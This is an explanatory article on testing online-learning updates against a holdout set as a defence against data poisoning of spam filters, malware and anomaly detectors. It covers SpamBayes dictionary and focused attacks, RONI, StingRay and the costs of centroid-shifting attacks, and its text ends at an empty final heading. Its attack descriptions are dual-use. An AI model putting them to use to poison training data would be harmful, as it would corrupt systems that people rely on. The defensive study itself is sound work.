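# Testing online learning updates on a holdout set before deployment, as a defence against data poisoning

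## How a holdout set decides whether an update is accepted

In a data poisoning attack, someone supplies or alters training examples so that the trained machine learning model misbehaves. The danger is most persistent in online learning, where models keep training after deployment. Spam filters and malware detectors usually need to do this because spammers and malware authors keep changing what they send. *Curie* (2016), a paper on defending one common type of classifier, distinguishes two methods. In incremental updating, the model changes with each new example. In periodic retraining, the operator stores new examples in a buffer and trains a new model on them after a fixed interval, or sooner if performance drops below a threshold. With either method, some of the data may come from an adversary.

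One defence against data poisoning is to test each update before deploying it. The operator compares the updated model (the candidate) with the model now serving users (the deployed model) on a holdout set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training and used only to judge models. In this acceptance test, the operator discards the candidate if it performs worse than the deployed model by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. An attacker who wants to do damage that the holdout set can measure must therefore spread it over many updates, with each update's share small enough to pass. This takes longer, and the operator may notice the attack in the meantime.

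### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Attackers can poison a model through the data it takes in from outside. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day, a volume that has pushed security vendors from manual analysis to pipelines that collect samples, extract features and retrain detectors automatically. Nobody can read that many files, so an attacker who gets a file into the pipeline has a fair chance of getting it into the training set. Models trained on web pages are similarly exposed. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and colleagues had demonstrated two possible poisoning attacks on 10 popular datasets. For example, an attacker can buy expired web domains that a dataset still draws on and put new content there.

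How much the attacker controls depends on the application. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two models of control. Under insertion, the attacker writes a limited number of examples but can put anything in them, as a spammer can with email. Under alteration, the attacker can change any or all of the data, but only by a limited amount. The paper's example of alteration is a detector that monitors network traffic volumes, where the attacker can add traffic in any time window but the window also contains other people's traffic. Outsiders usually create only examples of the malicious class, such as spam, and do not influence the legitimate ones.

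Researchers tend to assume the worst about what the attacker knows. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) assume an attacker who knows the entire data stream in order, the training algorithm and its settings, and any defences in use. The main limit is that the attacker may modify at most $K$ examples. Huang and colleagues also assume a public algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, though they warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) deals with attackers who watch how the learner behaves and adapt their poisoning to it. For an acceptance test, it seems prudent to assume that the attacker knows about the test and its tolerance. The holdout examples can more plausibly be kept secret, because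 they never have to leave the operator's machines.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) places attacks on a spectrum from indiscriminate to targeted. An attacker at the indiscriminate end may want to cause so many errors that administrators switch the detector off, while one at the targeted end wants only to get a particular intrusion through. A backdoor is a targeted change that takes effect only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. Attackers' aims also differ in timing, and Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish attackers who care only about the final model from those who want errors to accumulate throughout the run.

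### The procedure

With periodic retraining, the defence runs as follows.

1. The operator collects new examples into a batch while the deployed model goes on serving users unchanged.
2. The operator trains on a copy of the deployed model, or trains a fresh model on old and new data together. The result is the candidate.
3. Both models answer the same holdout examples, and the operator scores them.
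4. If the candidate's loss of performance is within the tolerance, it replaces the deployed model. If the loss is larger, the deployed model stays.
5. The operator logs the batch, the two scores and the decision.
6. After an acceptance, the operator keeps the old model, so that it can return to service if the new one turns out badly.

If a model learns from every example, the operator trains a copy continuously, tests it at intervals, and keeps the deployed version frozen between tests.

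"Sandboxing", as a name for this procedure, means keeping the candidate out of service until the operator has judged it. This use of the word has no established originator and is easily confused with the ordinary computer security meaning, isolating code. *Sandboxing to limit model exposure to unverified data sources*, a page by the security vendor Fluid Attacks, uses the ordinary meaning and describes a model that runs in an isolated container with a read-only file system and can load data only from approved locations. That isolation does not stop a poisoned example that arrives through an approved location.

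Comparing a new model with earlier ones on consistent test data before putting it into production is now standard advice, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives it to customers worried about poisoning. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), from the software company FlowX.AI, describes a fuller implementation for a document classifier that retrains on its own traffic. The operator names certain classes of document as critical. A candidate model fails if its F1 score, a measure that combines missed documents with false alarms, falls below the current model's on any critical class, or if it does worse on a frozen set of examples that are never used for training. Automatically triggered candidates wait in a queue, and the service switches to a candidate only after that candidate has passed.

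Răduță and colleagues tested rejection once, on a public collection of news articles with "Business" as the critical class. They gave 60% of the Business documents in the training data a wrong label. The candidate's F1 on Business was 0.345, against 0.609 for the model it would have replaced, and the check blocked it. Two candidates trained on clean data had improved to about 0.69 and passed. These results show that the check can both accept and reject updates, but this was the vendor's own test and used a very crude corruption, the kind a labelling bug might cause. A patient attacker would avoid such a drop in F1.

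Everything turns on the holdout set being clean. Yan, in *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, suggests holding out recent data, perhaps the latest seven days, and training on the rest. That keeps the set current, but an attacker who feeds the stream in those seven days is then feeding the judge as well. If the poisoned examples carry wrong labels, a candidate that has learned the wrong labels scores better for it. An older set with carefully checked labels avoids this at the price of going stale, and O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a textbook chapter, cautions that a stationary test set is not enough for a model retrained to follow a changing environment. (Benign drift, meaning change in the data that no attacker caused, can make a good candidate look bad on an old set.)

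The log should contain more than scores. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attack in which a poisoned update goes straight into a running model without human review. Its countermeasures include recording who submitted each update, verifying a cryptographic signature on the model's weights and checking that the training job followed approved settings. It also recommends measuring how far the weights moved, since an unusually large shift may indicate tampering. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, adds a fingerprint of the approved weights, which the operator compares before deployment and at each update. A check like this is needed to ensure that the deployed file is the one that passed the holdout test.

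The stored model matters because poisoning may be discovered only after a candidate has passed. Rolling back to it ends the harm to users at once, but the operator must also find and remove the bad examples in the buffer, or the next retraining will use them again.

### One decision, worked through

In an illustrative case, the holdout set has 2,000 examples and the tolerance is a loss of 1 percentage point of accuracy. On 40 examples, only the deployed model is right, and on 24, only the candidate is right. On the rest, both models are right or both are wrong. The candidate therefore gets 16 fewer examples right, a loss of 0.8 percentage points, which is within the tolerance.

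Another 2,000 examples from the same source would have given a somewhat different figure. With $b$ broken answers, $c$ fixed answers and $n$ examples, the standard error of the measured loss is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{64 - 0.128}}{2000} \approx 0.004,$$

or 0.4 points. Only the 64 examples on which the models differ contribute to the noise, which is the reason for using the same set for both. Had the operator scored two models of roughly 95% accuracy on separate sets of 2,000, the standard error would have been about 0.7 points.

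A rule based only on the measured loss accepts the candidate, because 0.8 points is less than 1. A stricter rule requires 95% confidence that the true loss is under 1 point. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is $0.8 + 1.645 \times 0.4 \approx 1.46$ points, so the stricter rule rejects the candidate. With 64 changed answers, it would accept at most 35 broken and 29 fixed.

Neither rule is simply the right one. Holding the standard error at 0.4 points, the chance of acceptance depends on the candidate's true loss like this:

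| True loss of accuracy | Accepted on measured loss | Accepted only with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 99% | 80% |
| 0.5 points | 89% | 35% |
| 1 point | 50% | 5% |
| 1.5 points | 11% | 0.2% |

A poisoned update that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point passes nearly nine times in ten under the lenient rule and about once in three under the strict one. The strict rule also rejects one in five harmless updates. A larger holdout set reduces this trade-off, but only slowly. The operator would need about 21,600 examples to be 95% confident that a measured loss of 0.8 points reflects a true loss of less than 1 point, assuming answers change at the same rate. These probabilities apply to a single decision on a fresh holdout set. Small accepted losses can add up over many updates, and reusing the same set makes its results less reliable.

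### Changes too rare to register

If poisoning changes the model's answers on only 0.1% of inputs, about two of the 2,000 holdout examples will be affected. Even if the candidate gets both wrong, the measured loss is 0.1 points, a tenth of the tolerance. There is also about a one in seven chance that the set contains no affected examples. A larger set of the same kind would not help. With 200,000 examples, about 200 would be affected, and the operator would measure the 0.1-point loss very precisely and still accept the candidate. A backdoor is even harder to detect this way, because ordinary holdout examples do not contain the attacker's pattern.

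Adding a separate test set of known attacks can help. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed that the defenders of an intrusion detector keep a special set for detecting poisoning, containing several known intrusions, variants of them, and some random points that resemble them. If the detector misclassified a disproportionate number of the intrusions after training, this could indicate that someone had compromised it. If the affected 0.1% of inputs is a family of intrusions that the defender already knows, a separate set of a hundred specimens, with its own tolerance, gives the defender a hundred examples that could reveal the damage, compared with two in the general set.

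The proposal takes up a few sentences in a section labelled speculative, and no experiment tested it. It is presented as a way to detect an attack, without saying explicitly that the operator should hold the model back until it passes. Its main limit is that defenders can include only what they have thought of, so the set will not contain a new intrusion that an attacker is preparing the way for. The critical classes of Răduță and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole classes of document and have the same limit.

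### Screening examples, batches and models

An operator can also look for poison before there is a candidate update to test. The most fine-grained screening checks individual training examples. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, the learner forces every arriving example into a bounded range, which rules out attacks that use extreme values. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) compared filters of this sort and found that one, the Slab defence, was often highly effective in practice. It discards examples that lie too far out along the line between the averages of the two classes. The study left targeted attacks and backdoors to future work. Screening individual examples can remove a bad one without discarding those around it, but tends to miss examples that look ordinary individually and do harm in combination.

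Screening by batch examines a group of examples together, typically everything from one source. It suits models that learn from distributed data, such as an anomaly detector that the security company F-Secure used to study defences against poisoning. The operator of such a model could examine all the data from one client before combining it with the rest. A client that sends a thousand individually plausible records may stand out when those records are examined together. An attacker who can pose as many clients can avoid this by spreading the records among them.

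The acceptance test evaluates the whole candidate model, so it measures the combined effect of all the examples, including effects that no inspection of the data would have predicted. It does not require knowing what poisoned examples look like. However, it does not identify which examples did the damage, and a rejection keeps the clean ones out of the model too. If 100 poisoned examples in a batch of 10,000 cause the candidate to fail, the other 9,900 cannot be used until someone has sorted them. Răduță and colleagues give an invented example in which the check blocks a candidate, staff trace the loss to a cluster of pages mislabelled because of an ambiguous template, and the next candidate passes after they correct the labels.

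## SpamBayes: testing each training email for harm

An operator can avoid discarding a whole batch by applying the acceptance test to one training example at a time. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this idea to SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) described two ways to poison the filter and a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much worse the filter gets when it trains on a given email. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tested RONI on more data. RONI stopped one of the attacks completely but did little against the other.

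### How an attacker misleads the filter

SpamBayes labels each email as spam, legitimate or unsure, and it learns by counting words. Suppose that a word occurs in a share $s$ of the spam emails in the training set and in a share $h$ of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is

$$\frac{s}{s + h},$$

so a score near 1 means that the word occurs mostly in spam. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the most telling words of a new message (at most 150) into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as unsure.

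Nelson and colleagues consider an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers. The organisation correctly labels every attack email as spam, so a check for mislabelled examples would find nothing.

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a huge number of common words. After training on them, the filter treats these words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Victims may then switch the filter off, which lets the attacker's advertisements through.

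An attacker needs relatively few emails to raise a word's score sharply. For example, in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a word that occurs in 2 spam and 20 legitimate emails has a raw score of 0.09. Training on 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. A word that occurs in 50 spam and 500 legitimate emails starts at the same score but rises only to 0.23. Most of the damage therefore comes from the less common words.

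Nelson and colleagues built one version of the attack from an English dictionary of 98,568 words and another from the 90,000 most frequent words in posts on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. The Usenet version did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. When the Usenet-based emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. However, these emails were so long that at 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set.

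The focused attack is meant to block one particular email that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid could send the victim spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The attacker does not need to know the whole text. In a test on 20 target emails, with 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's label for 60% of the targets.

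### How RONI tests an email

RONI starts with a set of training emails that the operator already trusts. In the experiments of Barreno and colleagues, this set contained about 1,000 emails, half of them spam. The emails came from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron.

1. The operator sets aside 25 spam and 25 legitimate emails from the trusted set for calibration.
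2. From the other 950, the operator draws 100 emails for training and 100 for a quiz set, which is a small holdout set. Repeating this gives three pairs of training and quiz sets.
3. For each pair, the operator trains one filter on the 100 training emails and a second filter on the same emails plus the new one.
4. Both filters label the quiz set. The operator works out how many more or fewer spam emails the second filter gets right, does the same for legitimate emails, and averages each change over the three pairs.
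5. The operator puts every calibration email through steps 3 and 4, to learn how much ordinary emails change the results.
6. The operator rejects the new email if either of its changes is more than three standard deviations below the median change for the calibration emails.

This is an acceptance test in which the candidate model differs from the existing one by one training example. The tolerance depends on how much harm ordinary emails do by chance, rather than being a fixed number of percentage points.

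The training sets have to be small because adding one example to a full training set usually has almost no effect, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. In their experiment with poisoned images, they could remove up to half of the training data at random without changing the wrong prediction that the poison caused. An email added to 100 others is much more likely to make a visible difference. The first version of RONI used training sets of only 20 emails.

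### Results against the dictionary attack

RONI rejected every dictionary email by a wide margin, since each one changed the quiz results by more than five standard deviations from the median. Barreno and colleagues also simulated an optimal attack, which no real attacker could carry out, using emails that contain every word that could occur in the victim's mail. The table shows how the filter performed when attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000.

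| Attack | Legitimate mail correctly labelled, without RONI | With RONI | Spam correctly labelled, without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.6% | 95% | 100% | 87% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% | 99% | 87% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| None | 97% | 95% | 80% | 87% |

The results with RONI are the same in every row because no attack emails remained in the training set. An acceptance test on the whole retrained filter would also have detected the damage, since a fall from 97% to 4.6% exceeds any sensible tolerance. But it would have rejected about 1,000 useful emails because of about ten bad ones.

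With no attack, RONI raised the share of spam correctly labelled from 80% to 87%, even though it removed only harmless emails. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary emails confuse the filter more than they help it. But RONI also lowered the share of legitimate mail correctly labelled, from 97% to 95% (the paper's text gives the starting figure as 98%), mainly because more of it was labelled unsure. Part of the gain may therefore have a simpler explanation, since a filter that rated every message as slightly more likely to be spam would show both changes.

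Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack emails in the training set and adjusting the filter's two thresholds after training, which worked much less well than removing them. With the adjusted thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all real spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

It is less clear how many spammers would have bothered to use the attack. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that a 2004 technical report had described a very similar attack and that he had not seen spammers use it since.

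### Why the focused attack gets through

RONI removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and only 25% when the attacker knew every word. It still raised the share of targets labelled legitimate, from 5.8% to 19% when the attacker guessed half the words, and from zero to 21% when the attacker guessed them all. In the latter case, the attack still succeeded about four times in five.

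The quiz sets contain too few emails that resemble the target. Training on the attack email raises the scores of the rival company's name and products, but this has no effect on a quiz email that mentions neither. Even a quiz email that shares a few of the words may keep the same label. For example, its message score could rise from 0.02 to 0.14 without crossing the 0.15 threshold, so the number of correct labels would not change. The filter can therefore fail on the target email while its measured accuracy stays the same.

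This also explains why RONI catches more attack emails when the attacker knows more. A longer list of the target's words includes more that also occur in other people's mail, so training on the attack email changes the filter's labels for more quiz emails. An attacker could presumably reduce this overlap by using only the target's most distinctive words.

As with rare intrusions, a larger quiz set of the same kind would not help, but a separate set might. For example, a firm that receives bids could test the filter on old bids from the same suppliers, especially if they follow a common template. Backdoors exploit the same gap in the quiz set, including when many parties train a model together.

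*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes StingRay, an attack designed to evade tests like RONI. The attacker takes harmless examples that resemble the target, gives each a few of the target's features, and discards any that would do too much damage on its own. The researchers tested StingRay on Drebin, a malware detector for Android apps. It made the detector miss the chosen malicious app in half of the attempts, while overall performance stayed at 99% of its earlier level. RONI found none of the poisoned apps in the 97 successful attacks on which it finished running. It also found no poisoned examples in a second test, on a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. Conditions were harder than in the SpamBayes experiments, because the researchers adapted RONI to work without a clean holdout set.

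The same study tested a variant, tRONI, that measures each example's effect only on the attacker's target. It corrected 15% of the attacks on the malware detector and 40% of those on the vulnerability predictor, but it also cut the predictor's overall performance by about a third. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that the defender must already know which input the attacker wants misclassified, which makes tRONI hard to use in advance. It still tests examples individually, so it can miss those that cause the error only in combination.

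### What the test costs

RONI rejected 2.8% of harmless legitimate emails and 3.1% of harmless spam. An organisation that trained on 10,000 emails a week, half of them spam, would exclude about 300 of them from training. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the three-standard-deviation rule would reject only about 0.13% of harmless emails in each of the two comparisons. A few ordinary emails evidently have unusually large effects on such small training sets.

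The test also made training about a hundred times slower, although Barreno and colleagues had not optimised their code or run the work in parallel. With three pairs of sets, testing 1,000 emails means training 3,000 extra filters and labelling 100 quiz emails with each. (The paper's discussion of overhead mentions five filters per email, which would mean 5,000 filters.) This is more practical for SpamBayes than for most models because its training consists mainly of counting words. The StingRay study did not run RONI on its image classifier because this would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold.

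RONI can also slow learning. When a user correctly labels a new kind of spam, the email may look more like the legitimate mail in the trusted set than like earlier spam. Training on it can then make the filter worse on the quiz sets, so RONI may reject an example the filter needed. Barreno and colleagues did not measure this effect, which they call hard to quantify. It matters more when the data changes quickly, as with new malware.

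The test also relies on the trusted emails being clean. The calibration emails determine the threshold, so poison among them makes the test more lenient. If ordinary emails have almost no effect on the quiz results and one of the 50 calibration emails is a dictionary email, the standard deviation becomes so large that RONI accepts any email that does up to about 40% as much harm as the dictionary email. With seven dictionary emails among the 50, it accepts dictionary emails themselves. Other defences can be even more fragile. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a finding that five defences relying on verified clean examples collapsed when less than 1% of those examples were poisoned.

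### Testing all the data from one source together

Testing examples in groups reduces the number of models to train and can reveal damage that the examples do only in combination. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), proposed grouping examples by provenance, the records of where each one came from, such as a device, user account or firmware version. For each source, the operator trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that source. If the second model does better on a trusted holdout set, the operator discards everything from the source.

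In the SpamBayes calculation above, one attack email would have raised the rarer word's score from 0.09 to only 0.13, while all 101 would have raised it to 0.83. If these emails came from one account, testing them as a group would measure their full effect. A group test would also catch examples that do no measurable harm until there are enough of them to change a prediction. A RONI-style test can pass every such example, because it adds each one to a training set that contains none of the others.

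Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of ten honest devices and two compromised ones, with 200 poisoned examples among 1,000. Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The group test needed at least 120 trusted examples to improve on having no defence, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing exactly the poisoned data. A calibrated version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets. But the simulation suited the group test, because compromised devices sent only poisoned examples and honest devices sent none. An attacker who mixed poisoned and useful data from the same device would be harder to catch, and if the test did reject that device's data, the operator would lose the useful part too.

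The group test could also reduce accuracy. With 50 examples per device and 10% of the devices compromised, the model was 85.8% accurate without a defence, 83.4% with the group test and 89.0% with RONI. One likely reason is that the group test discards a source if the model does even slightly better without it. This can easily happen by chance, and each mistake removes 50 good examples. When 40% of the devices were compromised, however, the model was 73.8% accurate with the group test and only 50% accurate with RONI, no better than guessing between the two classes.

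Honest sources can also fail the test because their data are unusual. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) applied RONI to the updates that clients sent to a shared model for recognising handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each had images of a different digit, and five attackers tried to make the model classify 1s as 7s. The holdout set contained all ten digits equally. An update from a client with only 4s made the model worse on the other digits, so RONI marked it as harmful. In every round, RONI gave a negative score to all the attackers and to nine of the ten honest clients.

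Provenance records can help even when the operator has no trusted holdout set. Baracaldo and colleagues propose splitting each source's data between training and evaluation, then judging the source by removing its examples from both. In a small simulation with 200 legitimate and 30 poisoned examples, removing the poison from only the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poison in the evaluation data now counted as errors. The test would therefore have kept the bad source. Removing the source from the evaluation data as well raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the test correctly identified the bad source.

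Testing all the attacker's emails together does not detect the focused attack. It makes their effect on the rival's name larger, but quiz emails without the name still get the same labels. Baracaldo and colleagues considered only attackers who want to lower overall accuracy.

If someone has already noticed a wrong prediction, the operator can measure each source's effect on that prediction instead. Lin and colleagues train many models, each on a random selection of sources, and use a regression to estimate how much each source contributes to the error. They tested the method on about a million Amazon reviews in 1,000 groups, 11 of which contained backdoor examples. On average, it found 97% of the poisoned groups, and 99% of the groups it flagged were poisoned. This took roughly 2,600 models, though they saved time by fine-tuning an existing model rather than training each from scratch. If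 a supplier complains that a bid never arrived, an operator could use the method to find out which accounts sent the emails responsible.

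## Retrained anomaly detectors: what a slow attack costs the attacker

RONI tests each email once, but an attacker can spread the poison over months of retraining. The operator then needs to know how much going slowly helps the attacker. Researchers have answered this question most precisely for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data looks like and flag anything that differs from it. Operators regularly retrain these detectors on recent data.

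In 2006, Barreno and colleagues analysed one of the simplest detectors of this kind. It represents each network event as a point in space, draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of past points, and treats any point outside the sphere as an anomaly. At each retraining, the detector adds to its training data only the new points that fell inside the sphere, then moves the centre to the new mean.

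This rule screens individual points by their distance from the centre, whereas an acceptance test screens whole models by their holdout scores. Both limit what an attacker can achieve in one update, and the sphere is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much effort the limit adds for the attacker. Barreno and colleagues chose it for that reason and did not present it as a state-of-the-art detector.

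### The cheapest way to move the sphere

Suppose the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, supplies all the new data, and wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that currently lies outside the sphere. The best place for a poisoned point is where the line from the centre to the intrusion crosses the surface of the sphere. The detector would reject a point further along the line, and any other point it accepts would move the centre less towards the intrusion. Each retraining shifts the sphere, so the attacker can place the next points a little closer to the intrusion.

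Let $M_i$ be the total number of points the attacker has supplied by the end of round $i$. The new points in that round all lie one radius ahead of the centre, so they move the mean by

$$\frac{M_i - M_{i-1}}{M_i} = 1 - \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

radii. In the first version of the model, the detector starts with no data of its own, so the first round moves the centre by a full radius even if the attacker supplies only one point. Over $T$ rounds, the centre moves

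$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

radii. Points placed early help the attacker at first, but they later weigh the sphere down, because the detector averages every new point with them.

To move the centre as far as possible, the attacker has to make the ratios in the sum small. If the first round uses one point and the total is $M$, the ratios multiply to $1/M$. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the attacker should multiply the running total by the same factor in every round. Solving for $M$ gives the least effort that can succeed:

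$$M \geq \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}.$$

For example, suppose the centre has to move three radii. Three rounds are not enough with any number of points, since every round after the first moves the centre by less than one radius. In four rounds, the attacker needs 27 points, supplied in groups of 1, 2, 6 and 18. With ten rounds the bound falls to about 10 points, and with no time limit it approaches $e^{D-1}$, or about 7.4. (The formula allows fractions of a point. An attacker who places whole points one at a time needs 11.)

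A real detector would start with clean data, which makes the attack much more expensive. With $N$ clean points in the average, the $k$th poisoned point moves the centre by at most $1/(N+k)$ radii. Adding these steps up gives

$$M \geq N\left(e^D - 1\right),$$

or about 19,000 points when $N$ is 1,000 and $D$ is 3. This bound assumes unlimited time. Repeating the earlier argument with $N$ clean points at the start gives $N\left[(T/(T-D))^T - 1\right]$ for an attacker with only $T$ rounds:

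| Retraining rounds | Poisoned points needed to move the centre three radii |
|---|---|
| 4 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 34,400 |
| 52 | 21,000 |
| No limit | 19,100 |

If the operator retrains weekly, an attacker who takes a year instead of four weeks needs less than a tenth as many points. The slower attack is also much less conspicuous, because it sends about 60 points in the first week and 1,270 in the last, compared with 3,000 and 192,000 for the four-week attack. However long the attacker waits, the attack still needs at least about 19,000 points, because the clean data is never dropped from the average.

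Each additional radius of distance multiplies the attacker's minimum effort by roughly $e$, or 2.7. Barreno and colleagues point out that a tightly fitted sphere is harder to attack, since the same distance then amounts to more radii. However, a smaller sphere also causes more false alarms, because it leaves out more of the normal data.

### Forgetting old data makes the attack cheaper

The attacker's effort grows exponentially only if the detector keeps all its past data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that keeping everything defeats the purpose of online learning, since a detector that holds years of old data cannot follow changes in normal behaviour. They analysed a detector that keeps only a fixed number of points, $n$, and drops an old one whenever it accepts a new one.

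The version that is easiest to analyse removes one point's worth of weight from the current centre each time. Every poisoned point then moves the centre by $1/n$ radii, no matter how many came before it, so after $i$ points

$$D = \frac{i}{n}.$$

If the radius is fixed, the starting data is clean and the attacker supplies every later point, moving the centre three radii takes 3,000 points with a window of 1,000. It takes about 19,000 if the detector keeps every point. If the detector drops a random point each time a new one arrives, 3,000 points still move the centre three radii on average.

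Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping whichever stored point is closest to the new one, which keeps the stored points varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and when the data had many dimensions, it moved faster than under the simplest rule. A larger window helps, since doubling $n$ doubles the number of poisoned points the attacker needs, but the detector then takes longer to adapt to benign drift.

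Attackers may also not need to move the sphere as far as three radii. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and compared them with 20 known exploits, describing each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. At such distances, keeping all the old data offers little protection. With 1,000 clean points, an attacker needs 197 poisoned points to move the sphere 0.18 radii if the detector never discards old points, and 180 if it does.

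In a test with 250 training requests, an attacker in full control of new data could get each exploit accepted by replacing between 2% and 35% of the original requests, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, with poisoned ones. The attack progressed at about half the speed that theory predicts for the simplest rule, partly because the poisoned requests had to be valid web requests and could not always be placed at the ideal location.

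### When most of the data is clean

An attacker rarely controls all of the new data. In Kloft and Laskov's next model, each new point is poisoned with probability $\nu$ and otherwise comes from normal traffic. The normal traffic does not change over time, its average lies at the original centre, and the detector accepts all of it. After $i$ new points of both kinds, the expected displacement is

$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

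The expression in square brackets approaches 1 as the attack goes on, so the expected displacement never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii. Each poisoned point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$ radii, while each clean point pulls it back, on average, by $D/n$. This pull gets stronger as the centre moves further, until the two effects cancel out.

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. With 20% the limit is 0.25 radii, and moving the centre three radii takes 75% of the data. A longer attack does not raise these limits. With a window of 1,000 points and a 5% share, the centre gets halfway to its limit after about 730 new points and 95% of the way after about 3,150. Individual attacks can move the centre more or less than the average, but the variation shrinks as the window grows.

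Rearranging the formula shows that the attacker needs to supply at least $D/(1+D)$ of the traffic, which ranges from 5.5% to 15.2% for the 20 exploits. Kloft and Laskov think generating this much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a busy, highly visible site, but it would presumably be far cheaper on an internal server that receives a few hundred requests a day. The limit also depends on normal traffic staying where it is. If normal traffic drifts towards an exploit, the attacker has less distance to cover.

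### Stopping when false alarms rise

Once the sphere has moved, some clean points will fall outside it. The detector raises false alarms on these points and leaves them out of retraining, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of clean points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator discards the current detector and restores a safe earlier version. Assuming also that normal traffic lies symmetrically around the original centre along the attacker's chosen direction, the expected displacement is at most

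$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

radii. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 that applies when the detector accepts every clean point.

Of the three cases, this one is closest to an acceptance test, since the operator returns to an older model if the new one does poorly on clean data. Kloft and Laskov also suggest storing new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence, and only then training on it. However, the check measures only false alarms. A detector can start accepting an exploit without raising more of them, and the operator would need known exploits in the holdout set to notice.

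The safeguard caps the damage under three conditions. The operator has to measure false alarms on clean data that the attacker has not influenced. The limit has to apply to the total false-alarm rate, so that each small shift counts together with all the previous ones. Finally, the operator has to return to a version from before the attack, which wipes out the attacker's progress, although the attacker can start again.

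If any of these conditions fails, the safeguard may only delay the attack. If the operator refreshes the test data with traffic that the detector recently accepted, the points that the moving sphere leaves out will gradually disappear from the test data. If the operator pauses retraining after an alarm but keeps the current centre, the attacker can continue from there when retraining resumes. A limit on the increase since the last update allows small increases to accumulate, a problem that holdout tests share.

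Even a properly designed limit does not help if the attacker can reach the target while nearly all clean traffic is inside the sphere. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the theory predicted quite accurately what share of the traffic the attacker had to supply. For the farthest exploit, the predicted threshold was 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, the predicted threshold was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

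Choosing the limit is also difficult. If it is too low, ordinary fluctuations will suspend retraining most of the time, and an attacker could trigger the safeguard on purpose to keep the detector out of date. Kloft and Laskov's detector started with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and they found 0.5% a reasonable limit. But they estimated the rate on a holdout set of 500 clean requests, where 0.5% is two and a half requests. If the true rate had risen to exactly 0.5%, a single check on a set of this size would find three or more false alarms a little less than half the time. An operator relying on one check would want a holdout set of several thousand requests.

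### Boiling-frog poisoning of a network detector

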